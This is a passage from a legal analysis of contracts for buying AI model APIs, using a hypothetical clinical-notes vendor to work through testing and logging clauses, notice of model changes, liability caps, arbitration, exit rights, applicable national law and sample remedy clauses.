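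> (1) The Buyer may test the Model at any time within its usage limits, and may give an independent tester a login for this purpose. Tests may measure accuracy, compare outputs over time or between platforms, and use any log probabilities the API returns. These tests are not reverse engineering, prohibited data extraction or competing use unless someone uses them to reconstruct weights or train a competing model. (2) The "Agreed Test" consists of the cases, instructions, settings, grading rules, number of runs and threshold in Schedule 2, which the parties will complete before the first run. After one result worse than the threshold, the Buyer may request the records in paragraph 5. The Buyer may end this order because of the result, or require the Provider to reverse a change, only if a second run confirms the result. (3) The Provider will not use the test cases to adjust the Model, or treat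 test requests differently from the Buyer's other requests. (4) For each Snapshot, the Provider will keep a dated log of the weights (identified by a hash), serving software, numerical precision, hardware type, routing rules, safety filters, hidden instructions and default settings. It will keep each entry for two years and include in every response an identifier that links the response to the log. (5) Within five business days of a request under paragraph 2, the Provider will send the Buyer the log entries since the Buyer's last satisfactory test. For filters and hidden instructions, a version number and general description are enough. (6) If the parties disagree about the cause, an independent expert bound by confidentiality may inspect the full log and, where the Provider still has the earlier configuration, repeat the Agreed Test on it. (7) The Buyer may share its results with its customers,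 regulators and advisers. (8) This clause prevails over the Provider's standard terms and policies.

Paragraph 2 gives NoteCo an explanation quickly but protects the provider from losing a contract over a chance result. A second run takes four weeks, which fits within the 60 days the notice clause allows for leaving. If the first result suggests a danger to patients, NoteCo should stop using the snapshot while it waits for the second.

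Paragraph 6 allows a comparison that NoteCo can't make itself. An expert who could run the earlier configuration could test both versions on the same consultations on the same day. If only the newer version failed, the cause would have to be a change recorded in the log.

The provider is likely to object that it updates its serving software constantly, and that the log would show competitors and attackers how its systems work. But it can generate the entries automatically, and NoteCo would see them only after a bad result. Providers also need records like these to trace their own faults; without them, Anthropic could hardly have worked out how many requests it misrouted in 2025.

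The identifier in every response would probably be the hardest term to get, because the provider would have to change its API for all customers. NoteCo could give up this term and match each note to the log by time, although this would be less precise if the provider was running two configurations at once. NoteCo should keep the two-year retention period, because it can't test against a record that the provider has deleted.

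## Enforcing the terms

A log entry showing that a filter changed is useful evidence, but to recover money NoteCo has to connect the change to a broken promise and a loss. Suppose NoteCo negotiated the notice clause but accepted the provider's standard terms on liability and disputes. The provider changes a safety filter without warning, and NoteCo's draft notes begin to omit allergies. NoteCo stops using the snapshot. It has no approved backup, so its hospitals go without the software for the 58 days it needs to test another model and give notice of it. NoteCo paid the provider $600,000 in the past year. It now spends $250,000 on revalidation (testing and approving the replacement) and loses $1.5 million in revenue.

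### Where the claim can fail

NoteCo has to show that the contract required notice of this change. Bridge and colleagues' template requires "reasonable advance notice of material changes", which leaves the parties to argue about what is reasonable and material. NoteCo's clause is more precise because it names safety filters and sets a 14-day notice period. However, it requires notice of a filter change only if the provider expects the change to alter answers for NoteCo's use or has test results showing that it will.

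NoteCo therefore also has to prove what the provider's staff knew, using the provider's test results, internal messages and approval records. An arbitrator can order the provider to hand these over, but arbitration usually involves less exchange of documents than an American lawsuit. The documents might also show an honest mistake, like the one Anthropic's engineers made in August 2025. If so, the provider didn't break its duty to give notice, and NoteCo would have to rely on its rights after a confirmed bad result on the agreed test, which don't depend on what anyone knew.

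To prove causation, NoteCo has to show that the change more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose faulty notes rose from four in 400 to 20 in 400. If nothing else changed, about four of the 20 would have been faulty anyway, so the filter accounts for roughly 16, or 80%. NoteCo can argue that the filter probably caused any particular faulty note. If the number had risen only from four to seven, the filter would account for three, or 43%. NoteCo then couldn't show that the filter probably caused any particular faulty note, even if the overall rise was real. The provider will also point out that a clinician signed every note, and that its terms make customers responsible for checking outputs.

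The missing notice may also have cost NoteCo much less than the change itself. The clause allowed the provider to change the filter after 14 days' notice. NoteCo needed 58 days to move to another model, so even with that notice it would have had no approved model for 44 days. On this view, the breach caused only 14 of the 58 lost days, or about a quarter of the lost revenue, and none of the revalidation cost, which NoteCo would have had to pay anyway. If the clause had required 90 days' notice, NoteCo could have finished testing before the change and blamed the whole outage on the breach.

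### What a $1.75 million loss is worth

NoteCo couldn't claim the full $1.5 million even without special terms, because the law compensates lost profit and NoteCo saved some costs while its service was down. If it saved $900,000, it lost $600,000 in profit.

Both providers exclude that loss. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential damages, "including lost profits". Even if these words cover only indirect lost profits, as NoteCo might argue, a California court would probably treat NoteCo's lost profits as indirect. In *Lewis Jorge Construction* (2004), the state's Supreme Court declined to treat a builder's lost profits on later projects as general damages, which are losses that flow directly from a breach. NoteCo's profits also come from contracts with other companies. Anthropic's terms leave even less room for argument, because they exclude losses of revenue, business and contracts.

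The claim for the $250,000 is stronger, but the provider could dispute it too. Both companies exclude "incidental" damages, a term that can cover the cost of dealing with a breach. Anthropic also excludes the cost of obtaining substitute services. NoteCo could reply that it is claiming for testing, not for the price of another model. The provider might then argue that NoteCo would have had to replace the snapshot within a year or so anyway, so the breach only made it spend the money sooner. If the clinicians who graded the notes are on salary, NoteCo will need time records to show what other work they gave up.

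| How the arbitrator sees the claim | Revalidation | Lost profit | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach caused the whole outage, and testing is a direct loss | $250,000 | Excluded | $250,000 |
| NoteCo would soon have needed half of the testing anyway | $125,000 | Excluded | $125,000 |
| Testing is an incidental loss, or proper notice would not have avoided it | $0 | Excluded | $0 |
| The provider caused the whole outage through gross negligence or wilful misconduct | $250,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |

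The award in the last row depends on OpenAI's exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which remove both the exclusion of lost profits and the liability cap. ConductAtlas quotes the same exceptions to the cap from OpenAI's business terms. They are hard to use because California's courts describe gross negligence as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. A provider that tested its filter but missed a side effect would probably not be grossly negligent. Anthropic's only stated exception is for indemnities.

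The twelve-month cap of $600,000 does not reduce the other three awards. NoteCo would gain nothing here by negotiating to double the cap, but a sentence defining revalidation as a direct loss could be worth up to $250,000. The cap depends on what the customer has already paid, so it matters more to a new customer. Two months into its contract, NoteCo would have paid $100,000 and could recover no more than that, even for testing.

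NoteCo also has to consider the cost of claiming. Suppose it has an even chance of winning $250,000 and would spend an unrecoverable $100,000 on lawyers and experts. Its average gain would be $25,000, and its managers would spend months on the case.

NoteCo could owe OpenAI more than OpenAI owes it. OpenAI's standard agreement requires customers to indemnify it against third-party claims related to the customers' applications, and the liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If a patient sued OpenAI over a missing allergy and won $2 million, OpenAI could ask NoteCo to pay. The indemnity has no exception for harm caused by OpenAI's breach. Anthropic's equivalent covers fewer claims and doesn't apply to the extent that Anthropic's breach caused them. OpenAI's federal agreement has no customer indemnity. A private buyer could ask for at least an exception like Anthropic's.

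### Claiming against a supplier NoteCo still needs

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires the parties to try to settle a dispute informally for 60 days before either can start arbitration. The party that starts arbitration pays all the filing fees, and a single arbitrator decides the case. Anthropic requires 45 days of informal discussion, followed by arbitration in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, or in San Francisco for everyone else.

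These delays matter most when NoteCo wants to keep a model running. If OpenAI gives 60 days' notice that it will retire a model, the model could be gone before arbitration begins. OpenAI's agreement lets either party go to court for an urgent order, but only to stop abuse of the services or infringement of intellectual property. Anthropic's agreement has a broader exception that lets either party seek such orders. California law also allows a court to grant temporary relief if an arbitration award would otherwise come too late, but NoteCo would have to persuade a judge to make a provider keep serving a model it wants to retire.

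Both providers prohibit class actions, so NoteCo can't share the cost of one with other affected customers. However, if 25 or more customers with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims against OpenAI within 90 days, one arbitrator hears up to 50 of the claims together. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private, so a ruling about an undisclosed limit or model change might never become public. A buyer therefore can't infer from a lack of reported cases that no customers have complained, or that those who did have lost.

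Meanwhile, NoteCo would still be sending its patients' notes to the company it was claiming against. Anthropic could respond by ending the contract on thirty days' notice, and OpenAI could decline to renew it. If NoteCo withheld payment, OpenAI could suspend it once its fees were overdue. To dispute an invoice, a customer must write within thirty days of the invoice date and pay the part it accepts. If NoteCo discovered in June that answers had been worse in March, it could no longer dispute the March invoice.

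OpenAI's federal agreement addresses this dependence by requiring the company to "proceed diligently with performance" until the parties resolve a dispute. NoteCo could ask for the same requirement, which would be a small burden on the provider as long as NoteCo kept paying undisputed fees.

### Leaving under OpenAI's five-day clause

NoteCo may prefer to end the contract rather than bring a claim. OpenAI's agreement lets it do this after OpenAI emails it about an update that materially reduces functionality. Suppose the email arrives on Friday 18 December 2026. The deadline for deciding is counted in business days, which the agreement doesn't define. If 25 December isn't a business day, NoteCo must decide by Monday 28 December. If it gives its thirty days' notice that day, the contract ends on 27 January. Even if NoteCo started its 58-day approval process on the day the email arrived, the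 process would end on 14 February, leaving NoteCo without an approved model for 18 days.

If the person who reads that mailbox is away until 4 January, NoteCo loses the right to leave under this clause. It could argue that the five days run from "receipt", while the agreement says only that an email is "given" when OpenAI sends it. That argument might help if the message never arrived, but is unlikely to if it sat unread in the right mailbox. NoteCo could then leave only if OpenAI became insolvent, closed or failed to correct a material breach, or by declining to renew at the end of the term. The update wouldn't be a breach unless it broke another promise, such as the documentation warranty.

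The five days don't start until OpenAI sends the email. If it never does, NoteCo could complain that OpenAI had broken its duty to notify, but NoteCo would have to prove that the update had materially reduced functionality. OpenAI could then send the email and argue that it had corrected the breach. NoteCo would get its five days, perhaps months after the update.

#### Whether the minimum commitment falls due

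Suppose NoteCo has committed to spend $1.2 million over two years and leaves after eight months, having paid $400,000. Section 11.3 of the May 2025 agreement makes unpaid commitments due immediately when the agreement ends, except when the customer terminates "for cause". If leaving under the five-day clause (section 2.3) doesn't count as termination for cause, NoteCo owes the remaining $800,000 for a service it can no longer use.

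The agreement doesn't define "cause". OpenAI would argue that the word refers to the ordinary grounds for termination, such as an uncorrected material breach. A customer can leave under section 2.3 even if OpenAI has broken no promise. OpenAI could also point out that its indemnity clause expressly refunds prepaid amounts if OpenAI ends the agreement because of an infringement claim, while section 2.3 doesn't mention a refund.

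NoteCo would rely on section 6.1, which lets a customer cancel a minimum commitment if the law requires it or another term specifically allows it. It could argue that section 2.3 is such a term, and that a right to leave is worth almost nothing if the customer still owes the whole bill. Under California's rules of interpretation, courts favour a reading that gives every clause some effect, and resolve any remaining uncertainty against the party that caused it, usually the drafter.

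OpenAI's reading is probably stronger. Section 2.3 allows the customer to terminate the agreement but doesn't mention the commitment, and under that reading the section is still useful to customers that have no commitment. The courts' rule against penalties may not help NoteCo either, because it mainly concerns sums payable for a breach, and NoteCo would not have breached the agreement.

According to ConductAtlas, the version in force since January 2026 keeps the five-day exit, the rule against refunds and the binding minimum commitments. A buyer should check whether its own copy still contains the sentence on immediate payment, which OpenAI's federal agreement omits. To remove doubt, a private buyer can state in its order form that leaving under section 2.3 is a termination for cause and cancels any unpaid commitment.

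### Laws that may override the terms

Courts in some countries refuse to enforce certain limits on liability between businesses. Whether a buyer can rely on these rules depends mainly on which law governs its contract. OpenAI and Anthropic choose Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law for everyone else.

#### California

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code invalidates contract terms that exempt a person from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury to another or violation of law. The state's Supreme Court applied it to a limit on damages in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025). VanLaw manufactured a barbecue sauce that New England Country Foods sold to the grocery chain Trader Joe's. New England alleged that VanLaw had offered to sell the chain a copy directly. Their contract excluded damages for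 lost profits. The court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, even if it leaves some other remedy available.

The court also held that companies can still limit their liability for a pure breach of contract. To avoid the limit, the injured party must show that the other side violated a separate legal duty of the kind section 1668 protects. If NoteCo's provider deliberately skipped a notice to save time, the cap would probably still apply, because the duty to give notice came only from the contract. If the provider's staff knew the filter had changed and told NoteCo that nothing had, NoteCo might have a fraud claim, which the cap would not limit. This rule is more useful to Anthropic's customers than to OpenAI's, because OpenAI's agreement already makes an exception for wilful misconduct.

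Claims based on a provider's silence are harder to bring. In *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), the same court allowed claims for fraudulent concealment during the performance of a contract, but only if the concealment breached a duty independent of the contract and exposed the victim to a risk that the parties could not reasonably have contemplated when they signed. A provider would argue that both sides knew models change, and the notice clause would support that argument.

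#### The UK, Ireland and Germany

Section 3 of the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 protects a business that contracts on another company's written standard terms. The other company can't use those terms to limit its liability for breach, or to provide a service substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, unless it can prove the terms are reasonable. A clause that lets a vendor replace a model freely might fail this test. But courts often accept liability caps between experienced companies, particularly when the customer could have bought elsewhere or insured itself.

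The Act gives little protection to a British company that contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, because their terms choose Irish law. Under section 27, a British court can apply the Act despite a choice of foreign law if the supplier imposed that choice wholly or mainly to evade the Act. That would be difficult to prove against a provider that uses Irish law for customers across Europe. Section 27 also removes the Act's protection when English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it, so an American company can't normally gain that protection by writing English law into its order form. The Act is most useful to a British hospital that buys finished software from a British vendor.

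Ireland has no equivalent general test for service contracts between businesses. Its Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 implies a promise to provide a service with due skill, care and diligence, but business contracts can exclude it. However, under the same Act, a clause that excludes liability for misrepresentation (false statements made before the contract) is enforceable only if it is fair and reasonable. A European customer may therefore have a better claim over a false answer about a model's limits than over a broken promise of quality.

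German law gives businesses the strongest protection of the three. Under section 307 of the German Civil Code, a standard term is ineffective if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party, even when that party is a company. Courts are particularly strict about terms that limit liability for gross negligence or for breaching duties essential to the contract. They remove an excessive clause entirely instead of narrowing it to an acceptable scope, and the ordinary rules on damages then apply.

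The German rules apply only if German law governs the contract, or if everything else about the contract is connected with Germany. A Berlin clinic can usually rely on one of these conditions if it buys from a German software vendor, but not if it buys directly from OpenAI's Irish company. The rules also don't cover terms that the parties individually negotiated, so a buyer that negotiates a small improvement to a liability clause might lose its protection against the rest of that clause. Germany's 2025 coalition agreement proposed relaxing the rules for contracts between large companies, so large buyers should check whether that has become law.

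#### False statements and deceptive marketing

A customer that relied on a false statement may have a claim for misrepresentation as well as breach of contract. In California, a clause stating that the written contract is the entire agreement generally doesn't stop a customer from proving fraud. The customer still has to show that its reliance was reasonable, which is difficult if the contract disclaims accuracy. Claims for negligent misrepresentation also require an actual statement, not just an omission. A customer could base one on "We tested this model on handwritten letters", but not on a system card's failure to mention handwriting. This is another reason for NoteCo to insist on written answers to specific questions.

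Laws against deceptive marketing help buyers less directly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about AI, but buyers can't sue under the statute it enforces. Under California's unfair competition law, a business that has lost money can sue to stop the conduct or recover money it paid, but it can't get damages.

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool much like NoteCo's that summarised patients' conditions. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

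NoteCo could face the same kind of action. If it repeats a provider's accuracy figure to hospitals and the figure is wrong, the hospitals or a regulator may pursue NoteCo, which would then have to recover its losses from the provider under a contract that caps liability. NoteCo should tell hospitals which figures come from the provider and which come from its own tests.

### Remedies that need little proof

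NoteCo can avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing in advance on what happens after a specified event. The values below are based on a monthly bill of $50,000 and the two-year commitment.

| Remedy | What NoteCo has to show | Value to NoteCo |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed credit for short notice | The dates of the notice and the change | $75,000 if notice is 30 days short, at $2,500 a day |
| Release from the commitment | A listed breach, or a confirmed bad result on the agreed test | Up to $800,000 after eight months |
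| Automatic right to leave | That a listed event happened | Time to choose; no money by itself |
| Funded migration | The event and its testing bills | Up to $150,000, if the limit is 25% of annual fees |
| Second supplier | Nothing | May avoid most of the outage |

**Fixed credits** are easiest to claim for retirements and new weights, because the dates alone prove a breach. They work less well for filter changes, where NoteCo must also show what the provider expected. Bridge and colleagues' template uses credits only for downtime, starting at 10% of the monthly fee, which is $5,000 for NoteCo. For an accuracy failure, it lets the customer end the contract after two consecutive bad measurement periods. If those periods were months, NoteCo could receive two months of faulty notes before it could leave.

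The provider would object that one late email could require it to pay thousands of customers, most of whom had lost nothing. NoteCo could address this objection by limiting the credit to customers that use the affected snapshot. It should also record how it calculated the daily amount, for example from the cost of hiring extra clinicians to finish testing sooner. California courts generally enforce a fixed sum in a business contract unless it was unreasonable when the parties signed. Irish courts ask whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss.

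**Release from the commitment** is worth the most money, and the provider has good reason to resist it, because it gave a discount in return for predictable income and may have reserved computing capacity. A customer that found a cheaper supplier could also use a notice one day late as an excuse to leave. NoteCo could offer to repay the discount it had received. If the discount was 10%, its eight monthly payments of $50,000 would have been about $55,600 each at full price, so NoteCo would repay about $44,000 and no longer owe the remaining $800,000.

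**An automatic right to leave** means the parties don't have to argue about whether an update was material. NoteCo should decide whether to use the right, and the contract should never end automatically, because NoteCo might need the old model while it tests another. The provider will worry about losing customers because of a chance test result, but NoteCo's testing clause already requires a second run. Bridge and colleagues would also let a customer reject a change that is likely to degrade the service. The provider would then have to keep the earlier version running for that customer.

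**Funded migration** makes the provider pay towards testing and moving to a replacement. Providers can fairly object that every customer has to replace its model from time to time, so NoteCo could claim only when the provider's breach forced it to move early. They can also fairly object that they can't control how thoroughly a customer tests, and a percentage limit deals with that. NoteCo shouldn't accept free model usage instead, because its revalidation cost $250,000, mostly for people's time, while 400 test notes cost about $8 at GPT-6 Sol's rates. Bridge and colleagues warn that a refund is often inadequate for a customer that has built its systems around a service, and suggest asking for help with the transition.

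**A second supplier** is the only one of these remedies that works while the parties are still arguing. NoteCo doesn't need the provider's permission to use one, although the provider may offer a smaller discount if NoteCo splits its spending. The provider can also argue that NoteCo's notes might get worse after a switch, because instructions written for one model often work badly on another. If keeping a second model approved cost $250,000 a year, and doing so prevented all $850,000 of revalidation costs and lost profit, NoteCo would break even with one such outage every 3.4 years. It would save money if it expected outages more often than that.

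A second supplier also protects NoteCo when nobody is at fault, as in the government-ordered withdrawal of Fable 5. OpenAI's agreement excuses both parties from liability for failures caused by events beyond their control, including government action, but it doesn't excuse them from making payments. Under the standard terms, NoteCo might therefore have to keep paying its commitment while the model was unavailable.

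### A sample clause

The following text combines the remedies that depend on the provider with answers to the problems of proof and loss:

> (1) "Disclosure Breach" means a failure to give, on time and accurately in all material respects, a notice, answer or record that this order requires. (2) If the Provider gives short notice of new weights, a re-pointed identifier or a retirement affecting a Snapshot the Buyer uses, it will credit the Buyer 5% of the average monthly fee for each missing day of notice, up to 25% of annual fees. Schedule 5 shows how the parties estimated this amount. (3) Within 60 days of learning of a material Disclosure Breach, the Buyer may end this order, on a date it chooses within the following 120 days. This is a termination for cause and cancels any unpaid minimum commitment. The Provider will refund unused prepaid fees, and the Buyer will repay any commitment discount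 it has received. (4) The reasonable cost of testing a replacement, rechecking past outputs and notifying customers because of a Disclosure Breach is a direct loss. The Provider will pay it up to the liability cap, less any credit for the same loss. (5) If the Provider does not produce a record that this order requires it to keep, an arbitrator will presume that the record would have supported the Buyer, unless the Provider proves otherwise. (6) While a dispute continues, the Provider will keep providing the services and the Buyer will keep paying undisputed fees. Either party may ask a court for an urgent order to preserve access or evidence. (7) The Buyer need not indemnify the Provider to the extent that a Disclosure Breach caused the claim. (8) These remedies are in addition to any others, and this clause prevails over the Provider's standard terms and policies.

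The 120 days in paragraph 3 would give NoteCo time to complete even the 90-day process that its large hospital customer requires. The provider may want a shorter period so that it can reassign the capacity. NoteCo could accept 60 days if it had already approved another model.

The provider will probably resist the presumption in paragraph 5 most, because a lost log could make it lose a case it would otherwise win. NoteCo could limit the presumption to records that the provider lost or deleted after NoteCo had reported a problem. The provider may also ask to fix the testing cost in advance to avoid a dispute over which costs arose "because of a Disclosure Breach", and that could suit both sides. If they agreed on $100,000, NoteCo would receive less than it spent, but it would no longer have to prove which of its clinicians' hours the breach had caused.
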